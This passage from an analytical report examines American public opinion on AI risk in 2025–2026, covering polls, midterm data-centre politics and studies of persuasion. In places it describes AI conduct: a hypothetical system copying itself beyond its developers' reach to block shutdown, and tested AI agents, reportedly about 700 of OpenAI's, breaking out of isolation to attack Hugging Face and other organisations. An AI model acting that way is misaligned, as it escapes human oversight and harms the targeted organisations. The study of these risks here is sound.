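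So low priority probably made the climate credits easier to cut, without being the main reason Congress cut them. The margins were narrow enough for a small issue public to have mattered. One more Republican senator voting no would have defeated the whole bill, unless party leaders could have won over another senator with concessions. Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, whose vote the leaders needed, got more time for wind and solar projects before agreeing to support the bill.

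The thermostatic model predicts that demand for climate policy will rise after the cuts. But the share of voters calling global warming very important to their vote was no higher in November 2025 than before the 2024 election. This is only a partial test, because the model is about whether people want more or less policy, and that can change even if they consider the issue no more important than before. The model also assumes that voters notice the cuts, and many had barely noticed the law.

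## What the public believed about AI, and how it ranked AI, by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans agreed that AI could endanger humanity, but few ranked it among the country's main problems. When AI became an issue in the November midterm elections, it was mostly because of data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems.

### Loss of human control

Few poll questions about AI clearly separate loss of human control, human extinction and misuse. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or correct important AI systems. It could happen suddenly, for example if a system copied itself to computers its developers couldn't reach and kept anyone from shutting it down. It could also happen gradually, if a bank, a hospital and an army each handed more decisions to AI because it was faster and cheaper, until nobody understood the work well enough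 to overrule it. Loss of control could lead to human extinction, but people could also survive it. Misuse differs from loss of control because a person is still directing the AI, as when a criminal uses it to break into a bank.

### How many people accept the risk

In September 2026, about eight in ten American adults told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace, and 8% too slowly.

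The first of these figures is a weak measure of how many people believe in the danger. Someone can think it very important for the government to prevent aircraft collisions without expecting one to happen. But respondents didn't call everything important, since only about half gave the same answer about promoting technological innovation.

Other pollsters asked whether AI could endanger humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, reported by Blaze News (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In October, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and endanger humankind.

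Fewer people agreed with stronger statements. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% thought extinction was likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

| Answer | Pollster, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
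| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September | 63% |
| AI could get out of control and endanger humankind | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 62% |
| Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September | 38% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or the risk is significant | Politico, September | 37% |
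| High risk of human extinction | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 33% |
| Human extinction is likely | The Argument, May and June | 27% |

A majority accepts that AI could be catastrophic, while about a quarter to a third think extinction is likely or the risk of it is high. The Reuters/Ipsos statement is easy to accept because it uses the word "could", so even a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred can agree with it.

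Loss of control also worries people less than misuse does. When Quinnipiac asked adults to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried about both, but more of them worried about misuse.

The public may find gradual loss more believable than sudden loss. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, almost twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. But that question was about individuals. Someone who can no longer plan a holiday without a chatbot has lost a skill, which is much less serious than a government being unable to overrule its own software.

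### How people rank AI

Jain's poll asked the same voters about extinction and about their priorities. Although 27% thought extinction was likely, only 6% of all voters listed AI as one of their top two issues. In total, 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

These figures imply that about 2% of voters both thought AI would probably wipe out humanity and ranked it among their top two issues. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 out of 27), compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Because the percentages are rounded, the true difference could be zero. Voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly any more likely than others to treat AI as a top issue, although this comparison can't show whether coming to expect extinction would change someone's priorities.

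Jain's title overstates these voters' indifference. Someone who ranked AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, would count among the 25% who "don't care".

Pew Research Center asked a less demanding question in October. Forty-four percent of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy (45%) and slightly ahead of environment and climate policy (41%).

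AI also ranked 11th in an October 2023 survey, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, though that list had 15 priorities. Axios reported that 27% of 2,203 adults called regulating AI a top priority and another 33% called it important but a lower priority. The difference between 27% and 44% isn't evidence of growth, because it is easier to call a subject very important to one's vote than to call its regulation a top priority.

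When likely voters had to name a single top issue in July 2026, 28% chose threats to democracy, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% healthcare, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). That left 16% for all other issues combined, including AI. The share choosing the economy had fallen 11 points in a month and the share choosing democracy had risen 10, so voters do change their top issue quickly.

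Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters in the midterms. In April, those surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) predicted which three issues would matter most. Six percent included AI or data centers, and 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Staff from the two parties gave almost the same answers about AI.

Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*. This may overstate political demand, because real candidates also have a party and positions on taxes, immigration and abortion. A lifelong Republican could give that answer truthfully and still never switch parties over AI.

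### The midterm voter polls

The AP Voter Poll, the largest survey that news organizations reported after the November 3 election, covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. According to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), about four in ten called the economy the top issue facing the country, roughly three in ten chose the state of democracy, and about one in ten chose immigration or healthcare. CBS News (2026) also reported that voters choosing one issue from a list ranked the economy first and democracy second.

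Voters also rated how much several subjects had influenced their vote for Congress. In NBC News figures that Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23% called data centers "crucial" and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Roughly half of voters called government corruption crucial, and about as many said the same of the cost of living.

The 23% appears to be the share of voters who called data centers crucial, not the share who called AI in general crucial. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the item as "data centers", while Boston 25 News and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both call it "AI data centers". A voter could call data centers crucial because she didn't want a noisy one near her street, without fearing AI at all. Another might worry constantly about losing control of AI but call data centers a minor factor because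 nobody planned to build one nearby.

These reports also aren't independent confirmation. The polling company SSRS conducted the AP Voter Poll for news organizations including CBS and NBC, and CBS's finding that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters matches the sum of NBC's two figures.

It is also hard to tell how many votes data centers changed. CBS reported that most people who opposed one in their community voted for Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed them and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. NBC found that 76% of all voters would oppose one locally, and a group that large must include many people who would have voted the same way regardless.

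The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, used an August survey of 1,000 adults to try to separate opposition to data centers from ordinary party loyalty. Among opponents of data centers, 48% planned to vote for the local Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with an intention to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But the direction of influence is uncertain, as it was for climate opinion in 2020. People who had already decided to vote against President Trump's party might have turned against data centers because Trump supported them.

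State and local ballot measures are better evidence of opposition, because a voter can reject a data center without changing parties. The Conversation reported that voters approved 40 of 41 measures restricting construction, although at least one concerned battery storage.

### Which concerns carry weight

The researchers also asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centers. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, often water use, 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% mentioned utility costs. Thirteen percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Some of that 13% may fear a loss of human control, but they are a small part of the 65% who opposed having a data center in their community.

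Electricity was a concern long before the election. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described an early 2026 poll in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern as AI improved, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. People can check their electricity bills every month, and residents who oppose a data center can speak at a zoning meeting.

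Suppose Ruth believes AI could get out of control, and a developer applies to build a data center a mile from her house. She doesn't know which candidate would keep AI under control, and may suspect that none could. But she knows the county commission will decide on the permit, and two of its members are on her ballot. She might base her vote on the data center even though she considers it the smaller danger.

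Some campaigners think voters' concerns about data centers go beyond water and noise. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the centers represent voters' fear "about being replaced by AI", along with rising energy prices and resentment of large technology companies. His group campaigns on AI safety, so he has reason to see a wider concern in the result. CBS's findings offer some support for his view, since voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose local data centers, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them.

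Many more people worry that AI will take jobs than that it will cause extinction. In March, seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June, 53% feared that it could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). That fear was fairly even across age, gender and education. In May, 78% told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to encourage the replacement of human workers.

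Fear for jobs could also influence how people see AI's other dangers. In the September CBS poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about AI in other respects and especially likely to want the government to restrict its use. Distrust of AI may instead lead people to expect the worst about jobs.

Pollsters may count some of the fear that AI will take jobs as concern about the economy or unemployment. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the potential loss of jobs, including his own. If Gallup asked him to name the country's most important problem, he might well say "jobs" rather than "AI".

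Privacy is another common concern that seems to have little weight in elections. In *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, Balara (2026) reported for Fox News that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, while 56% thought it hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped. Yet privacy hardly appears in the accounts of the midterm polls, which are about prices, corruption and data centers.

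Jain's explanation is that AI's dangers remain theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives. Voters in The Argument's poll opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two that already use AI most. Jain compared this with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but the political damage to Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended that right.

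### Differences between the parties

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are, but the parties are much closer on AI than on climate change. Pew grouped voters by which party's candidates they supported, while the other pollsters used party identification.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy is very important to their vote (Pew Research Center) | 66% | 15% | 51 |
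| High risk that AI increases economic inequality (ABC News) | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| Oppose a data center in their community (The Conversation) | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| AI is very important to their vote (Pew Research Center) | 54% | 34% | 20 |
| High risk of human extinction from AI (ABC News) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make decisions without AI (ABC News) | 68% | 55% | 13 |

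The largest partisan gap on AI concerns inequality, which the parties disagreed about long before anyone connected it with AI. In the Politico poll, 17% of voters on the left and 17% on the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. They disagreed more about whether to pause AI development, which 58% of those on the left and 44% of those on the right favoured.

Party explains less of AI's low ranking than it does of climate change's. In Pew's October survey, AI ranked 9th of 16 issues among supporters of Democratic candidates and 12th among supporters of Republican candidates.

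Voters who want AI kept under control also have no obvious party to vote for. About four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of those who identified with a party thought their own was better equipped to handle the issue. In November, voters were split over which party would handle AI better, according to Boston 25 News.

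That could change quickly if party leaders take opposite sides. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and President Trump rejected the idea, Blaze News reported. Brulle and colleagues found that such cues from politicians strongly affected concern about climate change. Opposition to local data centers is already somewhat partisan, with 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed in the Quinnipiac poll that WSHU described.

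### Outside the United States

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. South Koreans were much more likely than Americans to call infectious disease a major threat that year, so they don't worry less about everything.

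People can distrust AI and still use it. In its annual international survey of attitudes to AI, Ipsos (2026) found that a strong majority of people, including two in three of those under 35, didn't always trust AI tools but used them anyway. If people keep using a product they distrust, their distrust may also have little effect on how they vote.

### Belief was widespread before the summer of 2026

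In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organizations' computer systems. In September, current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone. If these events had persuaded many people that AI was dangerous, the share should have risen.

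Most people already seem to accept the danger. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Government Technology reported that 58% of adults in the August 2025 poll feared AI could "risk the future of humankind", while 20% disagreed. Sixty-seven percent thought AI would have consequences that people ultimately could not control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

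People had also wanted caution before the summer. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported that in December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured careful development of AI over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Between February and March 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% thought so in May. AP-NORC asked a different question in September, so its lower figure doesn't show that people had become calmer, but it doesn't suggest a surge in alarm either.

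If AI did become a higher priority in late 2026, the most likely cause is the spread of data centers, which raised local fears about water, noise and bills and gave candidates something to oppose. The reason was probably not that more people had come to believe in the danger. AI as a whole may not have become a higher priority at all. Gallup's technology category stayed at or below 1% through September, and the midterm polls measured concern about data centers but not how many voters were thinking of loss of control.

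The share who agreed held steady at 62%, but people who already agreed could have grown more worried between 2025 and October 2026 without changing their answer to Reuters/Ipsos. Some other measures of opinion became somewhat more negative. Reuters found that 73% of Americans were worried about the use of AI in June 2026, up from 68% in 2023. Gallup reported that attitudes toward AI became less positive in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. But the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between Quinnipiac's March and September polls, taken before and after the summer's incidents.

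COVID-19 became a priority as schools and businesses closed. The AI break-ins of 2026 caused no comparable disruption to most people's lives.

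## Would persuading people that AI threatens human control create political demand?

Most Americans already accept that AI could endanger humanity, so campaigners who want laws to keep AI under control have to turn that belief into action. Recent studies suggest that a talk or a short text can raise people's estimate of the danger or make them want the government to step in. There is much less evidence that warnings lead people to sign petitions, donate or change their vote.

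### Beliefs before and after a Harvard lecture

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people went to a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave to the same survey before and after the event.

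Respondents twice estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed the most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

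Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of about three people, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Although the question uses the word "priority", it measures whether people accept the risk.

The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and no comparison group answered the survey twice without hearing the talk. Some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Soares had an interest in the result as the book's co-author and as president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. The survey ended that evening, so it can't show whether anyone later wrote to a representative.

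Another campaigner, Noah Wilson, showed 100 people material about AI's catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. His pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, relied on participants' own reports of how much their views had changed, which are easy to exaggerate just after reading a warning.

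### Safety or innovation?

People also want governments to be cautious about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating it. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56% of the time and those that put innovation first roughly 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features.

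Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences. People who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not change how risky people thought AI was, so they can't tell whether a warning would strengthen that preference.

Every proposal in the experiment was about AI, so Lundgren and Tallberg measured how many people favour safety, but not how many would change their vote over it. The difference between the two may help explain how the United States can keep a policy that, by their analysis, fits the public's preferences worse than the European Union's or China's.

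### Intending to sign and signing

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured policy views and willingness to act in the same experiment. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned each person to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictional politician, or to read nothing. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

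Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about three points. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than the result, since only the optimistic and balanced statements had this effect.

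Across all the groups, almost 43% of participants chose a petition they intended to sign, but only around 3% signed on the petition website. The survey company had required the researchers to put the link at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match the signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment can't show whether the pessimistic statement affected whether people signed. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer affected their policy views.

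However, persuasion can change behaviour more than opinion. In two experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a chatbot urged people to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or democratic reform. The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. In the second experiment, it also raised the share who gave money they had earned to the organization behind the petition by 6.1 points.

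Support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in that experiment. The 19.7-point difference in signing is at least 0.39 standard deviations, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no choice can't exceed 50 points. The conversation therefore affected signing more than twice as much as opinion. If this also holds for AI, campaigners might gain more by asking people who already accept the danger to do something specific than by trying to make them more certain of it. But signing a petition takes seconds, and someone persuaded to sign by a chatbot may not vote differently months later.

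### Jobs, children or extinction?

Many campaigners think warnings about extinction are a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI seems unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives, whereas a parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot.

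In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last.

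This method, called maximum difference scaling, shows which messages people prefer but not whether any of them works, since one of the 18 would come first even if all were useless. People may also be poor judges of what would influence them. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to them with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement, also about jobs, did not make people more willing to sign a petition.

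*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the forum LessWrong, describes a British trial by an organization called Social Change Lab. The trial randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different dangers of AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index ranks the harms but doesn't show the size of the differences, so the gap between 100 and 14 might represent many people or few. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers everyone in the trial and doesn't show which harm produced the most signatures.

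| Study | What people saw | Beliefs and preferences | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | A talk on extinction | Mean estimate of the risk rose by 6 points | Not measured |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Pairs of proposed AI rules | Safety chosen 12 points more often than innovation | Not measured |
| Battiston and colleagues | A pessimistic statement about AI and jobs | Demand for intervention rose by 6.7 points | No significant change in willingness to sign |
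| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, second experiment | A chatbot promoting other causes | Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations | Signing rose by 19.7 points |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 short messages about AI | Jobs and children ranked first as reasons to act, extinction last | Not measured |

Both groups that found extinction to be a weak message want the public to mobilize. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they argue openly for a public campaign. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. These interests could lead the researchers to overstate how much messages matter, but they don't obviously favour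 one message over another. Many people in AI safety took up the cause because they feared extinction, so they probably don't welcome the finding that it is a weak message.

Other tests suggest that a distant danger can hold people's attention if it comes with a story. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which the most compelling of several stories was about an individual victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only story set in the future; the others came from news reports. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI in focus groups with liberals and conservatives, and its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story appealed to both. It began with current problems such as jobs and data centers, went on to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging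 Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ended with a future catastrophe. A campaign may therefore not have to choose between present harms and loss of control, although focus groups can't show which part of the story persuaded people.

### Would anger about data centers lead to rules on control?

The best evidence for campaigning on concrete harms comes from real campaigns rather than experiments. More than 800 community groups in 49 states were organizing against data centers in 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. A petition with about 1,800 signatures stopped a data center in a small Pennsylvania town. PauseAI, which campaigns about extinction, drew around 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to PauseAI, because marching takes more effort than signing a petition. The Pennsylvania residents also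 had a local official who could give them what they wanted, but no council in London can stop an American company from training a model.

But those residents have won once the developer gives up, even if the company builds the data center in another state and trains the same model there. People who protest because they fear losing control of AI would still be dissatisfied. This is the main argument for warning about control directly. A smaller movement that wants the right law may achieve more than a larger one that wants something else. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest that such warnings wouldn't make people care less about present harms.

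Supporters of the concrete approach reply that narrow campaigns can produce broad laws. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary of Trippenbach and colleagues' paper, concludes that campaigning on everyday concerns "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". The LessWrong essay gives the example of Molly Russell, a British teenager whose death a coroner linked partly to harmful online content. Her father's campaign contributed to the Online Safety Act, which regulates platforms far more widely than her case required. The essay suggests that laws on AI's present harms could similarly bring in testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, which rules on control would also need. It describes this overlap as "the least proven claim" in its argument, and one case can't show how often narrow campaigns lead to broad laws.

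### Waiting for a disaster, or doing without the majority

Some people doubt that any message will be enough and expect AI to become a priority only after a visible disaster. Their best example is COVID-19, which became a priority within weeks, although years of pandemic warnings had achieved little. Trippenbach and colleagues consider a possible counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that moved public opinion although no such war had happened. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If so, the film worked because a disaster had already happened, and AI has not caused a comparable one.

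Waiting for a disaster to create political demand is risky because the disaster may do irreversible harm and public attention may fade too soon. Attention to COVID-19 faded before governments had finished preparing for the next pandemic. According to the LessWrong essay, attention would last longer after an AI disaster because people's exposure to AI keeps growing, whereas a virus recedes. But as banks and hospitals come to depend more on AI, governments could also become less willing to restrict it.

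A small issue public could create political demand without waiting for a disaster or convincing the majority. In Jain's poll, about 2% of voters both thought AI would probably cause extinction and ranked it among their top two issues. In a district with 300,000 voters, that is 6,000 people. If 2,000 of them switched to the other candidate over AI, the margin would move by 4,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. Britons who favour regulation are also more likely to vote and to be politically active than those who don't, according to Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*. But being politically active doesn't mean they would vote based on AI, and they already have other causes.

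The movement to regulate AI was still poorly organized in mid-2025. An article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) argued that it lacked a prominent leader, a compelling story and money. Its supporters may also disagree about what to demand. Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports that only one of the messages it tested, about reining in the power of technology billionaires, appealed to both Green and Reform UK voters. People who join for that reason might not object to superintelligence in the hands of a government.

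Officials can also act without public pressure. According to the LessWrong essay, a three-person team from the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures by talking about catastrophe. Most protests achieve less, although signing a statement is easy for a politician. Companies can also lobby in private the same officials whom campaigners persuade. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that when the public isn't paying attention, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions, which in the United States currently favour the industry.

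Without public pressure, officials may not choose to work on loss of control either. *Regulating AI* (2026) analyzed reports by US state committees on AI and found that 44% discussed misinformation but only 13% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm.

### Who drove events in 2026?

The break-in at Hugging Face partly tested the idea that a visible event will raise demand. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack in July 2026, according to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test of their hacking skills. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September the company called for mandatory national safety rules. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission was also looking into AI companies, but Axios reported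 that its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

Voters seem to have had little to do with any of this. The share of Americans who thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind was the same in October 2026 as in August 2025. A senator in an election year may still have expected voters to approve of an investigation. Like Ebola in 2014, the incident disrupted few Americans' lives, so it is only weak evidence against the disaster theory.

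Officials played a larger role in two state laws that took effect on January 1, 2026. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill and asked a group of experts to advise the state. A year later he signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including loss of control over a model, and to report serious incidents. Anthropic supported it. The Illinois law addresses a present harm by barring employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and job applicants. It also requires employers to disclose when they use AI in employment decisions. Both laws passed without AI being a major public priority. In June 2025, people in the five countries the Seismic Foundation surveyed still ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

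These laws were at risk in 2025, when Congress considered banning state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99–1 to drop the ban from a budget bill, according to the EIN Presswire press release *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). Republican governors and state attorneys general had opposed the ban, so officials were again prominent in the opposition. But the 99–1 vote also suggests that few senators wanted to defend the ban to voters.

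Most of the campaign spending came from companies and wealthy donors. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reported that Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised $125 million to oppose candidates who favoured regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, according to the LessWrong essay. An early target of the advertising was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI bill and was running for Congress in Manhattan. EIN Presswire put both sides' combined spending in a June Democratic primary there at roughly $60 million.

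Such spending shows that donors expect politicians' positions on AI to matter, but it is weak evidence of what voters care about. A legislator in another state who saw the advertisements against Bores might drop an AI bill to avoid similar attacks, even if nobody in her district cared about AI. The attacks may also have helped Bores, since an analyst told GZERO Media that he could now present himself as a victim of "a small group of AI oligarchs". The same analyst expected AI to be "background music" in the elections, adding to people's worries about jobs and electricity prices. Candidates had reason to agree, since Abigail Spanberger had won the Virginia governorship in 2025 after promising to make data centers pay their fair share for electricity, rather than to keep AI under control.

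### Did the White House accord relieve the pressure?

In mid-September 2026, President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but no court can enforce the agreement.

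The timing suggests companies and the White House drove the accord. Voters had wanted more regulation since at least the spring, so their views can't explain why it came in late September, unless the approaching midterms made politicians pay more attention. A voluntary accord also suited a president who wanted to look responsive without imposing costs on the industry, because it might win over a few worried voters while giving donors no reason to oppose him.

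If the single action bias applied to people watching a government act, the accord should have made them less worried, even though it required little. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll shows no sign of this, but it is a poor test because someone can be relieved by the accord and still agree that AI could endanger humankind. In November voters approved nearly every local and state measure restricting data centers. Those votes don't show whether the accord reduced worry either, because the accord was not about water or electricity bills.

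Many people may never have heard of the accord, and those who had may not have trusted it. In Diffusion's British survey, only 10% of respondents were confident in voluntary industry guidelines. False hope would be a bigger danger if the public believed the companies had solved the problem.

The accord may have reduced the pressure on politicians more than voters' worry. A member of Congress who doesn't want to vote on a binding law can now tell a worried constituent that the companies have agreed to outside audits. To detect this effect, researchers would have to compare bills, hearings and letters to Congress before and after September 29, and account for the election campaign in the following weeks.

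### Gradual loss of control

A break-in or an accord gives people something to react to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of AI without any such event. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems fill more of these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to consider what people want. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anyone, simply because each organization chooses the cheaper and faster option. Organizations that refuse may lose out to competitors.

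Suppose Ruth's insurer starts using AI to approve claims, and hers is approved in a day instead of a month. Her county uses AI to assess property taxes and corrects an old mistake in her favour. Her employer lets AI plan shifts, and she gets the ones she asked for. If the county hands another 5% of its decisions to AI every year, AI will make half of them after ten years, but no single year will look like an emergency.

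Gradual loss of human control is harder to turn into a priority than climate change or a pandemic. In its early stages, the gap in Wlezien's model between what Ruth wants and what she gets shrinks. A warning would have to persuade her to give up a benefit she has now to avoid a loss at a time nobody can predict. Climate campaigners face a similar difficulty with cheap fuel, but they can point to floods and heatwaves.

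Waiting is also especially risky with AI. Voters and workers have influence because others depend on them, and a strike is a threat only if the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people may become alarmed only after losing much of their power to act. Elections would still take place, but officials who relied on AI for advice and administration might find it easier to ignore or shape the results.

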